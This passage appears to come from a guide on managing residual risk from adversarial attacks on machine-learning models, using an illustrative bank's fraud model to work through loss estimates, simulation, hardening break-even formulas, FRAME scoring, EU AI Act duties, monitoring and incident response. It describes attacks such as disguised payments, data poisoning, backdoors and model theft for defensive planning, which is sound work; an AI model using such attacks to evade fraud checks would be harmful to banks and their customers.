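Suppose criminals run 2,000 fraud campaigns a month against the bank and take €800 from each one that succeeds. Before hardening, the model passes 60% of their disguised payments, and after hardening it passes 15%. A separate team of analysts checks released payments and stops 40% of the frauds before the money is out of reach. These figures are illustrative.

If each campaign consists of one attempt, the monthly losses before and after hardening are:

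$$2{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.60 \times €800 = €576{,}000$$

$$2{,}000 \times 0.15 \times 0.60 \times €800 = €144{,}000$$

Hardening cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds to a quarter, but it reduces the loss by less than that if a thief whose payment fails can try again. If a campaign continues until it succeeds or has failed five times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds is $1-(1-0.09)^5 \approx 0.38$ with the hardened model and $1-(1-0.36)^5 \approx 0.89$ with the old one.

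| | Before hardening | After hardening | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 36% | 9% | 4.0 |
| Monthly loss with one attempt | €576,000 | €144,000 | 4.0 |
| Chance that a campaign of up to five attempts succeeds | 89.3% | 37.6% | 2.4 |
| Monthly loss with up to five attempts | €1,430,000 | €602,000 | 2.4 |

The ratio falls because extra attempts add little against the old model, where almost every campaign eventually succeeds, but add a great deal against the hardened one. Hardening nevertheless saves more money, about €827,000 a month instead of €432,000, so a vendor's claim of a fourfold reduction and a manager's estimate of the savings could both be correct.

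#### Attempts that aren't independent

Suppose instead that each campaign has a single disguise, which the model either always passes or always catches. A second attempt then helps the attacker only if the analysts caught the first. Losses with up to five attempts are about €950,000 before hardening and €238,000 after it, which brings the ratio back to four.

Thieves may also learn from their failures. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) presents an attack on card-fraud detectors using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. If the hardened model lets through 15% of first attempts, and this rate rises by five percentage points with each attempt to 35% on the fifth, 55.9% of campaigns succeed and the monthly loss is about €894,000.

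Under these three assumptions, the hardened model's monthly loss ranges from €238,000 to €894,000, although its failure rate on a first attempt is 15% in each case. The bank can use its records to narrow this range. If third attempts from linked accounts succeed more often than first attempts, the thieves are probably learning.

#### An attack that works repeatedly

So far, each campaign has ended with its first success. A thief who finds a kind of payment that the model always passes has no reason to stop, and may sell the method to others. Suppose that criminals use it for 500 payments a day, and that the bank takes ten days to find and block the pattern. The separate team still stops 40% of the frauds:

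$$500 \times 10 \times €800 \times (1-0.40) = €2.4 \text{ million}$$

A successful attack loses the bank €2.4 million, about four times its normal monthly loss with the hardened model. One such attack a year raises the average monthly loss from €602,000 to €802,000. However, the bank would lose about €600,000 in each of eleven months and €3 million in the month of the attack, so if it prepares for the average, it may not have enough money set aside.

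The number of such attacks will also vary from year to year. If they occur at random, once a year on average, about 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. The bank could report these probabilities alongside the average. The FAIR Institute recommends stating the chance of losing more than a given amount in the next 12 months when that is more useful than an annual figure.

Each day the attack goes undiscovered costs another €240,000. Hardening doesn't reduce that daily loss once a method works, though it may make such methods harder to find. Ordinary attack tests don't measure how much harder, because they count how many attacks succeed, not how often an attacker can reuse one.

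Raff and colleagues point out that an attack may stop working when the owner retrains the model, even if nobody has noticed it. They call quarterly retraining a slow way to stop an attack. At €240,000 a day, an attack that lasted 90 days would cost €21.6 million, and the same method might also work on the new model.

The bank must also pay for the aftermath. Suppose it returns to the old model for five days while engineers repair the hardened one. At the earlier rates for campaigns of up to five attempts, that adds about €138,000 in fraud. If an investigation costs €150,000 and there is a 10% chance of a €2 million fine, the expected total for the incident is about €2.9 million. If the fine is imposed, the total is €4.7 million. The FAIR Institute also lists lost productivity, the replacement of damaged assets, reputational harm and lost competitive advantage, so the assessor should check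 whether any of these apply.

### Ranges and simulation

The bank won't know any of these inputs exactly. Using a single best guess for each gives a single answer, which hides how uncertain it is. TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk* describes the usual alternative of estimating a range for each input, with expert help where necessary, and then running a Monte Carlo simulation.

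The simulation picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The assessor can then find the average loss and the share of results above any given amount. Wang, Neil and Fenton described a form of this method in 2019 and called FAIR one of the most popular models for measuring cybersecurity risk. The assessor can run the simulation in a spreadsheet or with the free software package *pyfair*, which takes a low, a most likely and a high value for each input and uses 10,000 simulations in its introductory example.

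Suppose the fraud team is 90% confident in each of these ranges for the hardened model:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a month | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 20% | 55% |
| Loss per success | €500 | €1,400 |

Multiplying the three low values gives €150,000, and multiplying the three high values gives €2.31 million. That range is too wide if the inputs vary independently, because they will rarely all be low or all be high in the same month. If each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value), the loss falls between about €260,000 and €1.3 million in 90% of simulated months and averages about €660,000.

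The 90% range again depends on the assumption that the three inputs are independent. A skilled gang, however, might make more attempts, succeed more often and aim for larger sums. If the inputs always rose and fell together, the 90% range would be the full €150,000 to €2.31 million. An assessor who suspects a connection should build it into the simulation.

These results also exclude the reusable attack, because none of the three ranges describes it. The assessor has to add it as a separate event that costs €2.4 million and happens once a year on average. The average monthly loss then rises by only €200,000, but the loss that the bank exceeds in one month in twenty rises from about €1.3 million to €2.9 million. Running more simulations wouldn't have revealed this, because they include only the events that someone has thought to put in.

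### When hardening pays for itself

With the break-even formula of Raff and colleagues, an organisation can work out how much accuracy it can afford to lose by hardening a model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that hardening takes away and $p$ the share of inputs that are hostile. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the hardened model gets hostile inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models cost the same when

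$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the average cost of errors per input with the ordinary model, and the right side is the same cost with the hardened one. Moving the ordinary errors to one side and the attacks to the other gives

$$c_a p(A-z) = c_n(1-p)z$$

The left side is now what hardening saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra ordinary errors. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that the organisation can afford:

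$$z^* = \frac{c_a pA}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p}$$

(Raff and colleagues' own simplified equation is missing a factor of $z$ in one term, so it is safer to start from the full version.)

If both kinds of error cause the same loss, this reduces to $z^*=pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so hardening reduces the expected loss only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. If an error on a hostile input causes ten times the loss of an ordinary error, accuracy can fall to 86.3%.

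#### If some attacks still succeed

The hardened models in earlier sections did not stop every attack. Raff and colleagues don't include this in their formula, but it is a simple extension. Suppose that a share $s$ of attacks still fools the hardened model, and that it gets the remaining hostile inputs wrong at its ordinary error rate. The limit becomes

$$z^* = \frac{c_a p(1-s)A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p(1-s)}$$

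With 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, the hardened model needs at least this much accuracy to pay for itself:

| Attacks that still succeed | If both errors cost the same | If an attacker's error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.05% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 94.24% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 94.52% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 94.90% | 94.05% |

When both kinds of error do equal harm, even a perfect defence is worth less than one point of lost accuracy, so the value of $s$ makes little difference. It matters much more when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error. The formula still assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, which overstates the benefit of hardening.

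#### The bank's own figures

The illustrative bank scores two million payments a day, or about 60 million a month. Even if all 2,000 campaigns make five attempts, hostile payments are less than 0.02% of the total, far below the 1% in Raff and colleagues' example. The bank can therefore accept only a very small loss of accuracy.

With one attempt per campaign, hardening saves €432,000 a month. If every extra error is a false alarm that costs €4 in analysts' time and inconvenience to customers, that saving would cover 108,000 false alarms a month, or 0.18% of payments. With up to five attempts per campaign, the saving would cover false alarms on 0.34% of payments. The two-point drop in accuracy from the earlier example would cost €4.8 million a month, far more than hardening saves.

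On these figures, the bank would lose money by using a hardened model for every payment, even though Raff and colleagues name banks as an exception to their advice against robust models. The bank might make money by using one only for a small group of risky payments. If 5% of payments go to new recipients, and all the fraud is among them, the limit for that group is 3.6 percentage points with one attempt per campaign.

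The bank also has to recover the cost of developing the hardened model. Suppose that hardening costs €500,000 and lowers accuracy across all payments by 0.1 percentage points. The extra false alarms cost €240,000 a month, which reduces the monthly saving from €432,000 to €192,000, so the bank recovers the development cost in under three months. If it has to repeat the work every quarter, it saves only €76,000 a quarter.

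These calculations require an estimate of $p$, the hostile share. Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of predictions to set a probable upper limit on it. If the bank checks 1,000 payments and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.3%. That limit is far too high to help here, because with one attempt per campaign the true share is about 0.003%. Lowering the limit to that level would take about 90,000 checks with no attacks found. For rare attacks, confirmed fraud cases are a better starting point, with an allowance for undetected ones.

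### When attacks do the most damage

The monthly estimate assumes that months are similar, but attacks may do more damage at some times than at others. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) reports that attacks on loan models did nearly twice as much damage during economic stress. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods using a measure of stock-market volatility, trained one model on each period, and attacked both in the same way.

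| Effect of the attack | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest half of loans (percentage points) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest tenth (percentage points) | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |

The doubling appears only in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in calm periods. At one threshold, missed defaults rose almost three times as much under stress as in calm periods, but the increases were only about 15 and 5, out of about 350 defaults in each test. The difference disappeared when the lender flagged only the riskiest tenth of loans.

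Baviskar calculated expected loss in dollars from the model's predicted probability of default, so the figure rises whenever an attack makes good borrowers look risky. It therefore doesn't measure money lost to an attacker. An applicant trying to get a bad loan approved would want the model to predict a lower probability of default.

Both models also had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 before the attack, which is implausible for predicting loan defaults. Baviskar attributes this to how easily the selected features separate the two groups. Some of those features were likely recorded after the borrower had repaid or defaulted, which would explain the perfect score. The study is therefore weak evidence that economic stress makes a real lending model easier to fool.

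A bank could lose more in a crisis even if its model gets no weaker. Suppose campaigns increase from 2,000 to 3,000 a month and overworked analysts stop 25% of released frauds instead of 40%. With up to five independent attempts, the bank's monthly loss with the hardened model rises from €602,000 to about €1.08 million. The bank can run this calculation without knowing whether a crisis affects the model.

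#### The timing of an attack within a sequence of decisions

Some systems advise on a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next, so a mistake that may be easy to correct early can ruin the result later. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, measured this effect of timing in CyberStrike, a computer game they built at the US research organisation MITRE. An AI agent controls four hackers who explore a network of eight computers and try to reach a target. Some computers defend others, and a hacker who attacks a defended computer can be put out of action for the rest of the game.

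The attacker in these tests tries to protect the network by giving the agent false information. Bissey and colleagues changed one item in what the agent saw at one step of the game. If this changed the agent's action, they played the game to the end and counted how many of the network's computers survived. They repeated this for different items and steps, then ranked them by the average number of computers that survived.

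Eight of the ten most damaging items concerned which computers defended which. The worst was a link between two computers, and hiding it could lead the agent to attack a computer whose defender was still active. Changing that item in the first two steps helped the agent, and fewer of the network's computers survived than without an attack. The greatest damage came in the middle of the game, around steps 10 and 15.

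Counting changed actions would have missed this, because an action that differed from the agent's original choice sometimes helped it. The agent was also more vulnerable in situations that were apparently rare in its training, which suggests that testers should include unusual cases.

The exact ranking applies only to this agent and this game, and each test included only one false observation. An attacker who could send several might do more damage or choose different moments. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review of similar systems, warns that the gap between simulation and real operations can give defenders a false sense of security. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo extend the search to groups of cooperating agents, using gradients to identify the most vulnerable messages, agents and moments.

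An organisation can use the same method on its own records by inserting a wrong output at different points in a past week, tracing the decisions that would have followed, and comparing the final losses. For the bank, much of the difference may come from staffing. The reusable attack causes a loss of €240,000 if it starts on a Tuesday and the fraud team finds it within a day, but €720,000 if it starts on a Friday evening and nobody investigates until Monday evening.

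## Accepting, reducing and monitoring the remaining risk

Once the assessor has estimated a likelihood and a loss for each scenario, managers have to decide which scenarios the organisation can live with. The order of priority depends on which figure they compare. These entries for the illustrative bank use illustrative figures:

| Scenario | How often | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
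| Individually disguised payments | About 9,000 successes a year | €800 | €7.2 million |
| A disguise that works repeatedly | Once a year on average | €2.4 million | €2.4 million |
| A backdoor in a bought model | 1% chance a year | €40 million | €400,000 |

The backdoor has the lowest expected loss but the largest loss from a single event. The bank needs to rank the attacks both ways, because it can budget for a steady loss but has to be able to survive a sudden one. The table should mark the backdoor's 1% probability as a guess. If the true probability is 10%, the backdoor's expected loss is €4 million, which is more than the reusable disguise's.

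Each scenario needs a written record that somebody else could check a year later. An entry for the reusable disguise might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | Thieves with stolen accounts, who learn only whether a payment went through |
| Evidence | The model passes 15% of disguised payments in tests. Nobody has measured how often a disguise works again |
| Likelihood | Once a year, estimated by the fraud team, with a range from once in three years to three times a year |
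| Loss | €240,000 for each day until the bank blocks the pattern |
| Controls assumed to work | Account freezes, and a team that stops 40% of released frauds |
| Decision | Reduce, with the name of the person who signed and an expiry date |

The assessor should also look at the scenarios together, because a manager who approves them one at a time may never see their combined risk. If seven independent scenarios each have a 5% chance of costing more than €1 million in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 30%.

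### Scoring attacks with FRAME

An organisation with dozens of models can't test and cost every scenario at the start. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a faster first ranking. The owner of a system chooses an attacker and fills in a questionnaire, and software then gives each attack on a fixed list a score from 0 to 10. The owner has to know the system but doesn't need to know anything about attacks on machine learning. The score has three ingredients:

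- **Feasibility.** Each attack depends on certain conditions, such as being able to alter the training data. The owner rates each condition from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the ratings. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
- **Success rate.** The software finds published attacks on similar systems and averages their success rates, giving more weight to closer matches.
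- **Impact.** The owner rates from 0 to 1 how much each kind of harm would matter, such as wrong answers, exposed data or slow service.

The software combines them like this:

$$L = 1-(1-F_d R_d)(1-F_p R_p) \qquad\qquad S = \min(10 \times L \times I,\ 10)$$

Here $F$ is feasibility, $R$ is the success rate and $I$ is impact. The subscript $d$ marks digital attacks, and $p$ marks physical ones such as printed patches. A purely digital attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 90% and an impact of 0.9 scores 6.5.

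The printed formula for impact contradicts the text around it. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but their equation is

$$I = \prod_i (1-s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of one harm. A severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, so the attack in the example would score 0.7 instead of 6.5. They probably meant $1-\prod_i(1-s_i)$, which behaves as the text describes and has the same form as their formula for $L$. Nobody outside the project can confirm this from the published scores, because the owners' answers to the questionnaire are confidential. Anyone who builds a tool from the paper should correct the formula first.

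The feasibility scale is also relative, so the most feasible attack on a system always gets 1, even if the bank has made every attack on the list much harder. FRAME can therefore rank the attacks on one system, but it can't show whether the system's overall residual risk has fallen, and scores for different systems aren't directly comparable.

#### The evidence behind the scores

A language model extracted the success rates from published papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8. They don't explain how they graded a record, so the 0.8 could reflect many small errors or a few useless records. When the software finds no exact match for a system, it loosens its criteria step by step. Since 56% of the publications are about computer vision, a payment model's success rate could come partly from attacks on photographs.

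FRAME was tried on six working systems, including a malware classifier for email and a controller for satellite beams. Developers and researchers who worked with the systems agreed with its rankings of the attacks, and three specialists gave the rankings 9 out of 10 on average. But the specialists answered as a group after seeing FRAME's output. A fairer test would have asked them to rank the attacks first. The paper also doesn't describe any attacks on the six systems to check whether the high-scoring ones worked better. The specialists found one gap in the questionnaire, which has no question about how many queries an attack needs.

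#### The score after hardening

Shapira and colleagues also show how the scores might change after adversarial training. In their example, a model rates product reviews for an online shop, and the shop displays the highest-rated reviews first. The attacker poses as a buyer.

| Attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by submitting many versions of a review | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion prepared on a substitute model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
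| Slowing the system, guided by its response times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system, prepared on a substitute model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copying the model | 2.682 | 2.682 |

Both evasion scores fell to exactly 30% of their old values. Shapira and colleagues multiplied each old score by a success rate from papers about adversarial training, and apparently used the same rate for both attacks. They don't report retraining the review model or attacking a retrained version. The 30% also appears in the made-up example they use to explain the method, so it may not be specific to this system.

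The calculation counts success twice, because the old score already includes a success rate. To update a digital attack's score, the new rate should replace the old one:

$$S' = S \times \frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}}$$

If the first attack originally succeeded 60% of the time (an illustrative figure), its new score is 2.99 instead of 1.795, so it still ranks highest. The same is true for any original rate below about 63%, so the double counting could lead a company to move on to slower-service attacks too early.

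The three unchanged scores are also an assumption. FRAME labels each attack only by whether adversarial training mitigates it, so it can't record when the training makes an attack easier, as it does for membership inference.

FRAME is still useful as a checklist because it includes attacks an owner may not know about, such as those that slow a model down. For scenarios ranked near the top, the bank should replace FRAME's scores with its own test results and loss estimates.

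### Choosing what to do about a scenario

Managers should set a limit before they see the estimates. Otherwise they'll be tempted to choose one that the existing system meets. Suppose the bank's board decides that fraud losses may exceed €2 million in no more than one month in twenty. In the earlier simulation, losses reached at least €2.9 million in one month in twenty, so the bank can't accept the risk as it stands.

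#### Controls outside the model

Delaying first payments to new recipients could bring the loss within the limit. Suppose all the fraud goes to new recipients, and a 24-hour wait lets the bank's checking team stop 70% of released frauds instead of 40%. A ten-day run of the reusable disguise then costs €1.2 million instead of €2.4 million, and the loss in a one-in-twenty month falls to about €1.5 million. But 100,000 payments a day would arrive late, nearly all of them legitimate.

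Raff and colleagues recommend several other controls of this kind:

**Signed data.** If the bank signs its training records, it can detect tampering with old ones. An attacker can then poison only new records, and the bank can return to an older set. Raff and colleagues also suggest keeping an archive of trusted data on a machine with no network connection.

**Restricted access.** The organisation can require a payment card, a key or a registered device before anyone may use the model. This barrier should be harder or riskier to get past than the model's own defences. For example, a bank might allow payments to new recipients only from a phone that the customer registered some time ago, which would hinder a thief who has just stolen a password.

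**Independent rules.** A hand-written rule helps if an attacker can't easily comply with it and still succeed. A thief can get around a €1,000 limit on each payment by splitting the theft into several payments. A limit on the total that one new recipient can receive from all the bank's customers is harder to avoid, because the thief would need more recipient accounts.

**Regular model replacement.** Replacing the model regularly can make an attacker's preparation useless. But the National Academies point out that retraining on operational data lets an attacker who can supply some of those records gradually shift the model in his favour, and they call this an inherent trade-off. The bank could reduce the conflict by retraining often but delaying the use of new records.

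The National Academies treat limits on access as the first line of defence. Such controls usually reduce accuracy less than hardening does, but they can inconvenience customers or make work for staff. The controls may also fail together. For example, the registered phone and the 24-hour delay do little against a thief who has persuaded the real customer to send the money and not to report it.

#### Accepting, narrowing and withdrawing

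Accepting a risk makes sense when the risk is within the limit and another control would cost more than it saves. This reasoning is weaker when the losses fall on people who had no say in the decision. A bank can decide to lose €800 of its own money, but a hospital that accepts a small chance of missed tumours makes that choice for its patients. The hospital should therefore ask whether a reasonable alternative exists before it compares costs.

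Narrowing the model's use limits it to decisions where its mistakes do little harm. The bank could let the model release payments of up to €1,000 and send larger ones to analysts. This suits a model with a few dangerous uses, but managers need to check that the analysts have time for the extra work. If the change increases their queue from 2,000 payments to 5,000 and they can review only 2,400, it creates a backlog that an attacker could exploit.

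Withdrawing a model removes the risk of attacks on it, but something has to replace it. A hospital that stops using a model to prioritise scans can go back to reading them by referral urgency and order of arrival, if it has enough radiologists. The bank has no comparable fallback for its two million payments a day, and would have to release nearly all of them unchecked or return to simple rules that thieves may already know how to avoid. Withdrawal is the right choice when the fallback would do less harm than the model under attack, so the bank should estimate the fallback's losses before an emergency.

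#### Who should sign

The person who accepts the remaining risk should be responsible for the loss and have the authority to switch the model off. The model's developers shouldn't sign alone, since they may have promised that it would work, and neither should the security team, which isn't responsible for delays to honest customers. At the bank, the head of payments might accept scenarios with an expected loss of up to €500,000 a year, while the board decides on anything that could cost more than €10 million in one event (illustrative limits). The board would then decide on the backdoor, despite its low expected loss.

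The person who signs to accept the remaining risk should see the assessor's doubts as well as the total. Someone who signs "I accept an expected loss of €400,000 a year, based on a guess of 1%" makes a more informed decision than someone who signs next to the word "low". Every acceptance should have an expiry date, after which the model needs a new signature to stay in use.

### What law and standards require

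The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirements. Its *Article 9* (European Commission) requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and use what they learn after release. They must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those they can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training.

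The article requires the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't define an acceptable level or specify who judges it. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, so they can't choose a threshold after seeing the results, but they can still choose a lenient one. The article doesn't cover losses to the operator's own business unless they come with harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

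The European Commission's *Article 15*, in the version from April 2026, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and security. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and address feedback loops if the system keeps learning after release. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate. It calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

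These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to two fixed dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

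Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late, but the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. A system already in use when the duties take effect is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An organisation that plans to harden an older model should therefore get legal advice on whether the hardening would count as a significant change.

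The illustrative bank's model probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excepts those used to detect financial fraud, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a legal commentary, adds that detecting fraud must be the system's main intended purpose. If the bank also used the fraud score to decide who gets a loan, it might lose the exception. Annex III also covers models that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so a benefits agency could face duties that the bank doesn't, even if both use similar software.

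In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST asks organisations to document residual risk but lets them decide how much is tolerable. Organisations also set their own risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. These cover threats, suppliers, testing and monitoring, but they don't include an acceptable attack success rate either.

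An organisation that follows all of these documents must still choose its own limits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, calls for further guidance on the Act. A single numerical limit for every system would make little sense, because a 5% attack success rate has very different consequences for phone top-ups and cancer scans. But without a numerical limit, two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both claim to comply.

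### Monitoring for attacks

The loss from the reusable disguise grows by €240,000 each day it goes undetected. To find it sooner, the bank can monitor the queries the model receives and the outputs it produces, and check a sample of its decisions.

Query monitoring looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the customer. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a user of a translation service may be copying the model if they appear to live in France but translate between many pairs of languages, none of which includes French.

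Because attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 500 of the bank's two million daily payments are hostile, and a monitor flags 80% of those and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would raise 400 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Reviewing all 2,400 would take up the analysts' entire day. Grouping alerts by linked accounts would reduce the work. The monitor could also respond to an unusual pattern with a short automatic delay and alert an analyst only if the pattern continues.

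A monitor can also compare the model's outputs with fixed limits and take over when an output falls outside them. In 2023, the National Academies described this as a common approach but noted that its effectiveness was still being studied. The bank could stop automatic releases to new recipients once the day's total passed a set amount. That would contain a very large attack but probably not the reusable disguise, whose 500 payments would be too few to stand out from the ordinary variation among 100,000.

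#### Checking a sample of decisions

Raff and colleagues recommend random audits for every organisation, whether or not it worries about attacks. Suppose the disguised payments make up 0.5% of payments to new recipients. Each day auditors investigate 100 of these payments at random, and they recognise half of the corrupted decisions they see. The chance that they find at least one that day is

$$1-(1-0.005\times 0.5)^{100} \approx 22\%$$

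The auditors take about 4.5 days on average to make their first discovery, but there is a 5% chance that they will have found nothing after 12 days.

The result depends heavily on where the sample comes from. If the auditors chose their 100 cases from all two million payments, of which only 0.025% are corrupted, the daily chance of discovery would fall to about 1.2% and the average wait would be about 80 days. The bank should concentrate its audits on the payments an attacker is most likely to use, and keep a few random checks elsewhere in case it has guessed wrong.

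The calculation also assumes that auditors have an independent 50% chance of recognising each corrupted decision. If they instead always recognised half of all disguises and never recognised the other half, they would discover an attack using the first kind in 2.5 days on average, but would never discover one using the second. Repeating the same inspection wouldn't help, so auditors need an independent check, such as a call to the customer, for at least some of the sample.

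More audits bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the bank would otherwise stop the attack after ten days, blocks the pattern on the day auditors find it, and pays €20 for each audit:

| Audits a day | Average length of the attack | Yearly saving on fraud | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | – | – |
| 100 | 4.1 days | €1.40 million | €730,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 days | €1.79 million | €1.46 million |

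With one such attack a year, the first 100 daily audits pay for themselves. The second 100 cost another €730,000 and save only about €390,000. The bank might get more from better audits than from more of them. (The average for 100 audits is 4.1 days here, not 4.5, because the attack ends after ten days in any case.)

One corrupted payment may not prove an attack, since the model also makes ordinary mistakes. But if the bank waited for auditors to find three before investigating, the average delay would be about 12 days, longer than detection takes without any audits. The bank should search for similar payments as soon as auditors find the first one.

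Under the AI Act, data from monitoring a system after release feeds back into its risk assessment. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans, so they can design them around the attacks they expect.

### Responding to an attack

The response depends on what the attacker did. Going back to an older model is a natural first idea, but it often doesn't solve the problem:

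| Attack | First step | Would an older model help? | Past decisions to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised payments | Hold payments that fit the pattern | Only if it catches the same disguise | Released payments that fit the pattern |
| Poisoned training data | Stop retraining | Yes, if the bank trained it before the first bad record | Decisions since the first poisoned model went live |
| Backdoor in a bought model | Switch to another supplier's model or simple rules | Probably not, if it has the same origin | Decisions with the suspected trigger |
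| Stolen copy of the model | Tighten limits on attempts and prepare a replacement | Only if the thief can't use his copy to practise against it | Released payments since the theft |
| Altered threshold or account data | Restore the settings and remove the intruder's access | No, because the model hasn't changed | Decisions since the alteration |

Rollback works only if the bank still has a clean copy. A gang might start poisoning the data in January through accounts that behave normally for months. If the bank discovers this in June but keeps only three months of models and data, it has no clean copy to restore. Because an attack may begin long before it is discovered, investigators should search old records, including past audit samples, for the earliest case.

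Staff should practise a rollback before they need one. The older model may require data fields that no longer exist, or its threshold may hold twice as many payments as the analysts can review. It may also be less robust, so fraud losses could rise while it is in use. To investigate properly, the bank also needs a record of each input, score, model version and threshold.

#### Reviewing past decisions

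Stopping an attack doesn't correct the decisions it has already corrupted. Over ten days, the reusable disguise produces 5,000 fraudulent payments among one million payments to new recipients. The bank can't investigate a million payments, so it searches for those that match the disguise's pattern. Suppose it finds 20,000. A team that can review 2,400 a day needs more than eight days, and should start with the newest payments because that money may still be recoverable.

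The search will also miss some fraudulent payments. Investigators can estimate how many by checking a random sample of the other 980,000 payments. If they check 3,000 and find no fraud, the fraudulent share is probably below 0.1%, but that could still be as many as 980 payments. If they recognise only half of the frauds they see, that upper limit doubles.

A hospital would have different priorities. It might first re-read the scans of patients whose treatment can still change, then contact the others. Organisations also have to look for false alarms. An attack that makes a model raise many of them may have left honest people with frozen accounts, and many of those people won't know why.

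If other organisations use the same model or supplier, a quick warning could spare them the same loss. Engineers should test the repair with the attack that succeeded and with variations on it. The National Academies warn that defences trained on known attacks don't work against new ones, so if the repair blocks only the exact pattern used, the attackers may change it.

### When to reopen the assessment

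An expiry date makes sure that somebody eventually looks at an accepted risk again. Some events should reopen the assessment immediately:

- Engineers retrain the model, move its threshold, or add or remove a defence. Even an improvement can weaken another protection.
- An outsider gains better access, for example because a copy leaks, the supplier publishes the parameters, or a new version of the app reveals the score.
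- Researchers break the defence, or a tool makes a known attack much cheaper.
- The bank confirms an attack, or another user of the same model does.
- Audits find more corrupted decisions than the assessment assumed. If it assumed 0.01% and the auditors find two in a week, the assumption is almost certainly wrong.
- The organisation uses the model for larger payments, different customers or a new kind of decision.
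- The people or systems around the model change. If the checking team loses a third of its staff, it may no longer stop 40% of released frauds.
- The law changes, or a new technical standard includes a test that the model hasn't passed.
- The organisation closes an easier route to the same money.

Better ordinary security can make attacks on the model more common, which is easy to overlook because the improvement looks like good news. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. If a bank stops thieves from talking customers into sending money, some thieves will look for another method, and the bank's old estimate of how often they attack the model will be too low.
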